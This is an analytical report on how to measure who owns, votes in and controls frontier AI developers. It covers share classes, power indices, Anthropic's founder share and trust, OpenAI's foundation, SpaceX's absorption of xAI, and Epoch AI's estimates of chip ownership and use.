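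The range for Amazon is harder to judge because its lower end is close to the 14.6% that Amazon owned after the listing, but its upper end is well below the 23.6% that Amazon would own after full conversion. INDmoney, an investment platform, showed how to get an estimate near 20%. Amazon's June accounts valued its Anthropic preferred stock at $92.5 billion and its notes at $97.9 billion. Dividing the sum by Anthropic's latest valuation of $965 billion gives 19.7%. INDmoney warned that this was an "implied economic estimate" and that the notes had an ownership cap.

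The estimate is close to Amazon's 19.2% on the widest count, but this is partly luck. Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion at the end of September, so the same method would have put its stake at 24.7%. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion that day, which would have put the stake at 23.1%. Amazon's holding appears to be the same in all three calculations, with only its accounting valuation changing.

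Dividing a book value by a company valuation is therefore a weak method when much of the stake is convertible notes. Even a rough share count is better. Anthropic's last private round priced a share at $58.90, so a valuation of $965 billion implies about 16.4 billion shares. Amazon's preferred stock and notes would have made up 21% of them. Anyone who knew the notes' conversion prices could have calculated this in June. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives the prices as about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note.

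Even a prospectus contains estimates until the offering has a final price. Two days before the listing, Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7% and Google 13.7%. Google had committed a fixed $10 billion, which would have bought 135 million shares at the assumed price of $74 but bought only 120 million at the final price of $83. Anthropic also sold more shares to the public than it had planned. Ownership measurements should therefore use the final prospectus, though in this case the error from using a draft would have been small.

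### OpenAI, without a public filing

After the reorganisation of October 2025, Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation held 26%, and employees and outside investors held the remaining 47%. Microsoft reported its stake on an "as-converted diluted basis", which is closer to Anthropic's widest share count than to the number of Anthropic shares outstanding. Comparing Microsoft's 27% with Amazon's 14.6% would therefore misrepresent one company's stake or the other's, depending on the question.

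OpenAI then raised $122 billion in a round that it closed in March 2026, mainly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The round valued the company at $852 billion including the new money. If all of it bought new shares at that price, the investors in the round own:

$122 billion ÷ $852 billion = 14.3%

Shareholders who bought nothing in the round keep 85.7% of their previous percentage. If Microsoft and the Foundation bought no shares, Microsoft would hold about 23% and the Foundation about 22%. However, $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion commitment depended on later conditions. Without that $35 billion, Microsoft would hold about 24% and the Foundation about 23%.

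On these numbers, no shareholder is likely to own as much as 30% of OpenAI's economic rights. They don't show whether Microsoft or the Foundation now has more, because the gap was originally only about one percentage point and a small purchase could reverse it. Share awards to staff since March would reduce both stakes. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant should have its own row in the table, with the percentage left blank.

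A prospectus would supply most of the missing ownership information. When OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June, it said "it may be a while" before a listing, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. No public version of the prospectus had appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI has to publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so a complete ownership table should be possible shortly before the shares begin to trade.

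### xAI and the choice of company

In the February merger, SpaceX paid for xAI with its own shares, on terms that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI's former shareholders therefore received a fifth of the combined company. An investor who had owned 10% of xAI and nothing in SpaceX now owned 2% of a company that makes rockets, runs a satellite network and develops AI.

A researcher could now use any of three tables to show who owns this developer. A table for xAI in January would list that investor at 10%. A table for the AI unit today would have a single row, with SpaceX at 100%, which is accurate but gives the reader almost no information. A table for SpaceX would list the investor at 2%, or slightly less since June, when SpaceX sold new shares worth about 4% of the company in its public offering.

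The third is the one to use, as for any lab inside a larger company, but it makes economic rights harder to measure. SpaceX's shares are a claim on all its businesses together, so working out how much money a 2% holder has at stake in AI requires valuing each business separately.

The merger also gave AI holdings to investors who had never bought any. Google has been a SpaceX shareholder since 2015, when SpaceX had no AI laboratory. Google now owns part of a direct competitor to Google DeepMind, in addition to its stake in Anthropic. It acquired this interest without making a trade, and a table last updated in January would omit it.

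### Chinese developers

The amount of public information about who owns the leading Chinese developers varies widely. Alibaba publishes annual reports, and Z.ai and MiniMax have had to disclose their large shareholders since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. ByteDance, which is private, says that outside investors own about 60% of it, its founder about 20% and its employees about 20%. According to Chinese company records that the press reported in early 2025, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned about 84% of the company. New investors would have reduced his share.

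Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is also private, but its investor Alibaba has to report to shareholders. Alibaba disclosed in its annual report for the year to March 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot. Moonshot has raised money several times since, so Alibaba's stake is probably well below that now. Alibaba has also invested in MiniMax and Z.ai while developing its own Qwen models, so, much like Google, it owns shares in its competitors.

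Look-through ownership works less well when one company controls another through contracts instead of shares. China restricts foreign ownership of some internet businesses, so companies such as Alibaba sell foreign investors shares in a Cayman Islands company. That company controls the restricted Chinese businesses partly through contracts with their legal owners, an arrangement known as a variable interest entity. The contracts provide no ownership percentage to multiply. An analyst can treat them as 100% ownership, as accountants do, but should flag that link because it depends on Chinese courts and regulators continuing to accept the contracts.

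### Sovereign funds

Several governments own parts of frontier developers through their investment funds. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led a $30 billion Anthropic funding round in February 2026. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Any xAI shares these funds still held when xAI merged with SpaceX became SpaceX shares.

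The sizes of the stakes are mostly unknown. Funding announcements, such as the one GIC (2026) published for Anthropic's Series H round, usually name investors without giving their percentages. But we can calculate an upper limit on what each investor bought. Anthropic sold 77.6 million preferred shares in the main part of that round, each convertible into ten ordinary shares. Together, the buyers received about 5.9% of the company, measured after its listing, so no fund can have obtained more than that from the sale. Any earlier purchases would add to a fund's stake, and each needs the same calculation.

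Tracing a sovereign fund to its final owner is easy because the chain ends at a government, but interpreting the result is harder. Although MGX's stake in each company may be small, together the stakes give one state-backed investor an interest in three of the five American developers. Separate ownership tables for each company would not show this overlap.

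## Working out who holds the votes and picks the board

An ownership table shows economic rights. Turning it into a table of votes takes one more fact, the number of votes that each share class carries. Voting power is the share of all votes that a holder can cast on a given matter:

Voting power = (holder's shares × votes per share, summed over all classes) ÷ (all shares × votes per share, summed over all classes)

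The formula needs a separate calculation for each kind of decision, because a share that counts in one election may not count in another.

### Musk's votes at SpaceX

Before SpaceX listed, Elon Musk held 12.3% of its Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 93.6% of its Class B shares, which carry ten. Together they gave him 85.1% of the votes. For these percentages to be consistent, there must have been about 117 Class A shares for every 100 Class B shares.

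| For every 100 Class B shares | Class A | Class B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shares | 117 | 100 | 217 |
| Musk's shares | 14.4 | 93.6 | 108 |
| All votes | 117 | 1,000 | 1,117 |
| Musk's votes | 14.4 | 936 | 950.4 |

Musk therefore had 85.1% of the votes and about 50% of the shares. The vote-equity gap is a holder's percentage of the votes minus their percentage of the economic rights, so Musk's was about 35 percentage points.

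Many press reports put Musk's stake at only a little over 40%. Much of the difference probably comes from his billion restricted shares, which he can vote now but may never own outright. If these shares carry ten votes each and are separate from the 3.79 billion ten-vote shares in his trust, SpaceX would have had about 11.1 billion shares in all. Leaving the restricted shares out of Musk's holding would then reduce his stake to about 41%, while leaving them out of SpaceX's total as well would give 45%. Reports can also differ because some count Musk's unexercised options or use figures from before the merger with xAI.

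A measurer should count the restricted shares as votes but list them in a separate row under economic rights. On that basis, the gap was about 44 points.

Musk's voting power was expected to fall to 82.4% after the listing. Most of that fall must come from a change in which shares the calculation included, because SpaceX sold only about 4% of the company, and adding that many Class A shares to the table brings Musk down only to 84.4%.

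The votes matter mainly because they decide who sits on the board. SpaceX's Class B holders elect a majority of the directors by themselves, and both classes together elect the rest. According to SpaceX, Musk picks the majority as long as he has more than half of the Class B votes. He also picks the rest as long as he has more than half of all votes.

Musk could sell a lot of stock before losing either power. Class B shares generally turn into Class A when he sells them, so each sale shrinks the class in which he needs a majority. If the other Class B holders kept their shares, he could win ordinary votes with about 12% of the company, all in Class B, and elect most of the board with just over 3%.

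### Why 50.1% can be all the power

Voting power is a percentage of votes, which is not the same as influence over the result. If three shareholders hold 50%, 49% and 1% of a company's votes and a resolution needs more than half, the largest holder needs one ally to pass it, and either of the others will do. The holder of 1% therefore has as much influence over the result as the holder of 49%.

Power indices measure this by counting how often a holder's vote decides the outcome. A holder is decisive in a combination of holders that could pass a resolution if the resolution would fail without their votes. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, counts these cases across all such combinations and gives each holder's share of the total. In the example, the largest holder is decisive three times and the others once each, so their scores are 60%, 20% and 20%.

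In Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's 1954 index, holders join in support one at a time, and the decisive holder is the one whose votes take the total past the threshold. Each holder's score is the share of possible orders in which they are decisive. Three holders can join in six orders, so if the largest is decisive in four of them, the scores are 67%, 17% and 17%.

A holder with 50.1% of the votes can pass any ordinary resolution alone and block any that others propose. Both indices give that holder 100% and everyone else zero, even if a single rival has the other 49.9%. A move from 49.9% to 50.1% can therefore completely change who has control, even though it barely changes a table of votes.

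A higher threshold reduces the large holder's power. If a resolution needs two-thirds of the votes and thousands of small holders share the other 49.9%, the large holder needs another 16.6 percentage points, about a third of the small holders' votes. In the Shapley-Shubik calculation, the large holder is decisive whenever at least that share of the small holders' votes comes before its own, so it has about 67% of the power. A measurer should always state the threshold with the index.

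Both indices treat every alliance as equally likely, but shareholders' friendships, contracts and habits make some alliances more likely than others. The results are most useful for finding holders whose votes can never change the outcome, and for testing what happens if two holders always vote together.

### Anthropic class by class

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
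| A | Public investors, staff, venture funds, co-founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
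| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Choosing and removing four of the seven directors | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust's four seats and the founders' 50.1% should not be added together, because they are not parts of one total.

Most coverage gives the founders' voting power as 50.1%, but they also own about 1.66 billion ordinary shares. If every outstanding share outside the partners' stakes and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is Class A, there are about 8.47 billion of them. The founders have a fifth of that class, which is worth another 9.8% of the general vote:

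50.1% + (1.66 ÷ 8.47 × 49.9%) = about 60%

They own 12.6% of the company, so their vote-equity gap is then about 47 points. The extra votes don't affect ordinary resolutions, which the special share already decides, but they could matter for resolutions that need a larger majority.

Selling more Class A shares can't dilute the special share. A sale by Amazon can't either, although its Class N shares would generally become Class A when sold to an unconnected buyer. In both cases, the new votes would come out of the 49.9% that Class A holders share. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the special share.

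The 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei votes on behalf of charitable funds should count toward his voting power and the funds' economic rights, though they carry only about 0.03% of the general vote.

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that Founder LLC votes as a majority of its members choose, so any four of the seven can direct the special share. Amodei has one of the seven votes. If each of the other six were equally likely to vote either way, they would split evenly 31% of the time, and his vote would decide the outcome. The same is true of Jack Clark and every other member. Benjamin Mann has no vote in Founder LLC, although Anthropic told Dina that it was still fair to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

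If a majority of its members can't agree, Founder LLC has to split its 50.1% in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The ordinary shareholders, among whom the founders are still a large group, then decide the outcome. Seven members can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains, but if one member leaves, the remaining six can also split three to three.

The special share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, fewer people are needed to direct the share as members leave. With three left, two could control a majority of the general vote.

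Once the special share is gone, Class A holders will decide general matters. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will be divided into three groups serving three-year terms. This slows hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at one annual meeting.

### Who could overrule the trust

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty at the time of the listing. Zinner reports that the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must give advance notice of their choices to the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven founders. This gives a founder early warning of who may soon be choosing most of the directors, though the notice requirement does not include a veto.

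The right to appoint four directors also gives the trust less control when a seat is empty. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of preferred stock had elected. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could generally break a tie, so the three directors the trust had not chosen could have outvoted the three it had. A table that lists only "four of seven" would not show this. One of the trust's four seats also has an extra approval requirement, so whoever gives that approval belongs on the list of parties that can block an action.

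Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. They would have to change the rules that give the trust its four board seats, because only the Class T share counts in elections for those seats.

The charter gives shareholders little means of overriding the trust. Before the listing, converting the Class T share into an ordinary share required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes, and loops found no provision for overriding the trust without its agreement. Delaware law also generally gives a class its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its rights. The more likely route is through the trust's own rules. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust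 and its powers without the trustees' consent.

How much help the founders would need depends on the size of the supermajority. The figures below assume that it applies to the general vote and that the founders start with 60%.

| Threshold | Other Class A shares the founders would need |
| --- | --- |
| Two-thirds | About 1.2 billion |
| 75% | About 2.6 billion |
| 85% | About 4.3 billion |

Staff, venture funds and other long-standing investors hold about 5.8 billion shares between them. At two-thirds, the founders might well need only the employees' support. At 85%, they would need nearly three-quarters of the whole group, so they would almost certainly have to win over outside investors too.

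Class E could change the calculation, because it gives employees votes that don't depend on how much stock they own. Popular AI describes those votes as covering specified protections. If the trust's powers are among them, employee approval would be a separate requirement, regardless of the count of ordinary shares.

Mowshowitz's claim is therefore credible if it refers to rewriting the structure. A measurer should record that the founders and employees together may be able to change the trust, with the threshold beside the entry, but should not record them as choosing its directors.

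### The other developers

Control of Google DeepMind and Meta's lab depends on shareholder votes at Alphabet and Meta. Every listed American company sends its shareholders a proxy statement before the annual meeting, with a table showing the largest holders and how many votes each has. Microsoft and Amazon are useful comparisons because they supply and part-own developers but have no founder with a majority of the votes. The figures for these four companies are rounded from recent proxy statements.

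| Company | Leading holder or group | Votes | Economic rights | Vote-equity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX, before listing | Elon Musk | 85% | 41% to 50% | 35 to 44 points |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 13% | About 48 points |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | About 60% | 12.6% | About 47 points |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 52% | About 6% | About 46 points |
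| Amazon | Jeff Bezos | About 9% | About 9% | Close to zero |
| Microsoft | Large fund managers | Under 10% each | Mostly their clients' | Depends on who counts as the holder |

Musk has the most votes in the table but may have the smallest gap among the four founder-controlled companies, because he also owns so much of SpaceX. The gap shows how far someone's power exceeds their financial stake, not how much power they have, so sorting developers by it would put the most firmly controlled one near the bottom of that group.

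Meta is the simplest case. Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares give him a majority of the votes, so he can elect every director on his own, and he scores 100% on both power indices.

Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, have roughly 27% and 25% of the votes, so neither has a majority alone. The Shapley-Shubik index would give the two of them about half of the power if they and thousands of small shareholders all voted independently, and all of it if the two always voted together. The proxy statement lists the percentages, but anyone measuring control has to judge from the founders' past votes, or from any agreement between them, whether to count them as one holder.

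Amazon and Microsoft have one vote per share. Microsoft's largest holders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which vote the shares while their clients receive most of the gains. Listing only the managers would give each a vote-equity gap of several points, but a manager that depends on clients is in a much weaker position than a founder with the same number of votes.

OpenAI doesn't fit in the table because the OpenAI Foundation's right to choose the company's directors doesn't depend on its stake. A voting-power calculation for board elections would give the Foundation 100%, which is 74 points more than its 26% stake as of October 2025.

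The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders to elect its directors. The existing directors choose new ones, and the chain of control ends with them. Many of them also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the company whose directors they have the power to dismiss, so using that power would often mean dismissing themselves.

Ellen Aprill, an emeritus professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept some separation between the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. A measurer should count how many directors serve on both boards and update the count with each appointment, because the Foundation's power to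 dismiss company directors would be more credible if most of its own directors had no seat on the company's board.

### Altman's dismissal and return

The OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other four made the decision, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

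More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and this revolt helped bring Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors behind the dismissal, also signed.

A power index for the board would have given each director one-sixth of the power and Microsoft and the employees none. It would have correctly shown who could dismiss Altman, but it would not have helped predict whether the dismissal would last.

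Some of the weakness was visible in October 2023. Four votes out of six was the smallest possible majority, so losing one vote would have ended it. Most of the staff worked in California, where employers generally can't stop people leaving for a competitor. Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it on, so it could offer the staff somewhere to continue their work. The press had also reported a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which gave the staff a financial reason to fear a crisis.

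Anyone recording the board's powers could have added two columns, one for the people whose cooperation a decision needs to take effect and one for what those people could do instead. For "Dismiss the chief executive", the entries would have been "employees" and "move together to Microsoft". This would have shown that the power depended on people outside the boardroom, though nobody could have calculated the odds of a revolt from it.

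The board's formal power still had some effect. Altman returned without his board seat, which he regained only in March 2024. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had caused the dismissal, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened.

The same columns are worth filling in for Anthropic. If directors chosen by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders could not reinstate him with their 60% of the general vote, because that vote elects only three directors. Employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, so they might have more influence in such a dispute than their Class E shares alone give them.

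### Founders or trustees

Anthropic planned the founders' extra votes partly to protect them from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. This is the best argument for founder control of an AI developer, because shareholders could otherwise replace a board that gave up revenue by delaying a dangerous model. Founder control also makes it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the technology. Shareholders had a say in the arrangement, since Anthropic asked them to approve it before the company listed, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported.

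The obvious objection is that these votes protect a reckless founder as well as a cautious one. Anthropic believes its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but later shareholders who disagree can't act on that view. The special share also has no fixed end date and could last for decades, because it depends on how many founders stay.

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that listed with more than one share class since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. This may be because founders of strong companies are better able to insist on extra votes. Even if the extra votes caused the higher returns, that would show only that founder control had been good for shareholders, not that it makes a frontier developer safer.

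A trust is meant to provide a check that founders can't. Anthropic describes its trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission, and the trustees have no financial stake in delaying or releasing a model. They can replace a majority of the board without any shareholder's agreement.

The trustees' independence is harder to establish. The founders helped select the first trustees, who then began choosing their own successors. Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so if they disagreed with a decision about one model, they would have to act through the directors they appoint.

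The trustees' expertise is another difficulty. The four trustees at the time of the filing were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz regards them as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems a fair description of their careers, though trustees who choose directors need good judgement about people at least as much as technical knowledge.

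The trust has enough formal power that anyone measuring control should list it first among those who pick Anthropic's board. They should record separately how willing the trustees are to use that power against the founders. The best evidence of that willingness would be a case in which the trustees appointed or removed a director over the founders' objections.

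## Counting who owns AI chips and who uses them

Training a new model takes chips, but companies rarely publish how many they own or use. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate datasets on the chips that manufacturers sell, the companies that own them, the developers that use them and the data centres that house them. Epoch bases its owner figures on its sales figures, and some of its user figures on its owner figures, so an error in the sales figures can affect all three.

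### From a chipmaker's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips, but it reports its sales in dollars, not in numbers of chips. To estimate those numbers, researchers at Epoch AI take its quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, split it among chip models using executives' comments to investors, and divide each amount by an estimated average price. They could check the results in late 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The estimated total was only 2% too low, but a Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the computing power of a Hopper, so the estimate of computing power was about 7% too low.

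Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for 90% of those, or about $12 billion. The researchers estimate a price for each type of TPU from what it costs to make and Broadcom's profit margin, then divide the $12 billion by these prices.

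The count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips is based on the company's statement that it had 1.4 million by early February 2026. The count for Huawei is based on outside estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis).

To convert these chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares the peak number of 8-bit operations that each chip can perform per second, a type of arithmetic that developers now use widely to train and run models:

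H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak operations ÷ an H100's peak operations)

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second and a Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion. Amazon's fleet of Trainium2 chips therefore comes to:

1.4 million × (1,299 ÷ 1,979) = about 919,000 H100-equivalents

H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical performance. Epoch AI considers the unit most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Running a model for users depends more on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to an index on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page that includes both factors, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore probably understate how much the owners of the newest chips can do for their customers.

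### Dividing the chips among owners

Nvidia has told investors several times that its largest four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one spends. Epoch AI estimates each customer's share by combining analysts' estimates with press reports of large orders and companies' own figures for capital spending. Analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Epoch AI raised this to about 13% for 2025, because an unchanged share would have meant that Nvidia's chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during a rush to build AI data centres. It puts Microsoft at 21%, Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and Oracle at 7% to 8%.

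Large customers also get a discount, so their share of the chips is bigger than their share of the revenue. If half the market pays 10% less than everyone else, the average price is 95% of the full price. Each dollar from a large customer buys about 1.06 times as many chips as the average dollar (95 ÷ 90).

TPUs and Trainium chips are simpler, because through 2025 the researchers could assign every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. They group Chinese companies together. For SpaceX, they count the chips in its data centres.

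The five largest hyperscalers owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned a quarter of the world total, or 4.98 million of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 4.25 million to 5.85 million. TPUs made up three-quarters of Google's compute, so a ranking of Nvidia's customers would wrongly put Meta ahead, with 1.84 million H100-equivalents in Nvidia chips to Google's 1.23 million.

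An older Epoch AI newsletter puts the same five companies' share of the world's compute at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. These figures are lower than the current 71% and 63%, probably because of an error that Epoch AI corrected on 15 April 2026. The dataset had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about 5%. Dividing 71% and 63% by 1.05 gives 67.6% and 60%, which match the older figures. The changelog doesn't link the correction to the newsletter's figures, but anyone who compares the two pages without knowing about it could mistake the difference for a rise in concentration.

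The 71% figure stops at the end of 2025 because the data for early 2026 weren't final. Sales since then have been large enough to change the shares. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Those chips amount to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than half of Google's total TPU capacity at the end of 2025.

Google may not own all of the new TPUs. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of them directly from Broadcom, whose chief executive spoke of supplying 1 gigawatt in 2026. One gigawatt would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Assigning every TPU to Google was right for 2025, but for 2026 it would probably overstate Google's share and miss the chips Anthropic is starting to own.

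### Estimating use separately

Sales records don't show whose models run on a chip, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a different calculation for each developer, depending on the available evidence.

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, measured in electrical power. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The researchers estimate which Nvidia chips that power was running, which gives a total of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A second method, starting from the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, gives 1.64 million.

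The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence. It starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could each explain part of the difference.

For Google DeepMind, the researchers start from Google's chips and work downwards:

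4.98 million owned × 69% running × 46% used by DeepMind = about 1.58 million

Google's finance chief said about half of the company's AI compute serves its cloud business. The researchers estimate that DeepMind's work uses 35% of that half, mainly to run Gemini models for business customers, and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. The even split comes from Google, but the 35% and 57% are largely guesswork. The share used by Meta's lab is similarly hard to estimate, because Meta also uses many chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

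The table shows the estimates Epoch AI published in September 2026, next to what each developer or its parent owned. All figures are for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Owned by the developer or its parent | Used by the developer | 90% range for use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
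| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | About 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

Google owns by far the most AI compute and OpenAI and Anthropic own the least, but OpenAI probably ranks first in compute used and Anthropic third. Google owned nine times as much compute as SpaceX, but Google's lab used only about two and a half times as much as SpaceX's lab, SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI used slightly more than SpaceX owned because it also rented some.

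The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. SpaceXAI was almost certainly behind both of them and Anthropic. Adding the two columns together would count some chips twice, since Google's 4.98 million includes chips that Anthropic rents.

By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. In May it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, one of its two large data centres near Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips from October, probably equivalent to another 280,000 H100s, for $920 million a month. Together, the two deals cover at least two-fifths of SpaceX's mid-2026 total.

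Counting by owner would still credit all of this compute to SpaceX, while counting by user would credit much of it to two of SpaceX's rivals. How easily SpaceX could take the chips back depends on the terms of each contract.

### Which way the errors push

Using Google's total as a stand-in for Google DeepMind is the most serious mistake in this kind of count, because it makes the lab look about three times as large as it probably is. The true ratio is uncertain, and DeepMind could have used anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the chips Google had running. SemiAnalysis estimated that training for DeepMind alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If half went to the cloud business, only a tenth would be left for search, advertising and everything else, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong or measures something different.

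The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ slightly in what they count. Cloud companies sell access to both developers' models. Anthropic pays for the chips involved, so its estimate includes them, and they make up roughly 10% of its total. OpenAI's estimate leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. Including them could raise OpenAI's estimate by as much as 25%, to 2.2 million, and would widen the company's lead.

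About a quarter of the compute from Nvidia chips belongs to owners outside the hyperscalers, SpaceX, CoreWeave and the official Chinese group. Many of these "Other" owners are probably neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. Counting them as a single owner would greatly overstate concentration, while counting them as many tiny owners would understate it, though probably not by much. Epoch AI found no other neocloud close in size to CoreWeave, the largest, which had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than SpaceX.

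The official figure for China, just over 5% of the world's compute, is too low because it leaves out smuggled chips. The researchers estimate that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise China's share to between about 7% and 13%. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia, so the correction moves compute from "Other" to China and hardly changes the hyperscalers' 71% share.

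Customs records show that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, which is within that range, and 72% in the United States. These records show where chips are, not who owns them. Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI notes is generally legal under American export rules, so even the corrected share understates the compute they can use. But "China" covers many competing companies, so counting it as one holder would overstate concentration.

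Most of the ownership data count chips when the manufacturer delivers them, which overstates how many a fast-growing owner can use. Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold during 2025. At that rate, the fleet at the end of September was 72% of its year-end size. If chips take three months to install, more than a quarter of Google's weren't yet running at the end of the year. SpaceX's figure mostly counts chips that were already running, so the table somewhat exaggerates Google's lead over SpaceX in ownership.

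Retired chips matter much less because most chips are new. The datasets never subtract retired chips, which favours companies that bought early. But if Google had scrapped a tenth of the stock it had at the end of 2024, its total a year later would be less than 3% lower.

Leases and joint ownership can make the figures too high or too low. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but the dataset credits all of it to SpaceX, which overstates SpaceX's holding. Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, so its holding understates the compute it controls. The dataset also leaves out the custom chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which slightly understates both companies' holdings.

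### Checks from satellites, permits and power

Because large data centres are hard to hide, researchers at Epoch AI can use satellite images, building permits and company statements to estimate how much power a site can supply to its computers, and from that how many chips it could run. For Colossus 2, it is unclear from SpaceX's filings when the chips after the first 110,000 started running. The satellite-based model still put the site at 110,000 chips in January 2026, so the researchers gave only a one-in-three chance that any of the next batch had been running at the end of 2025.

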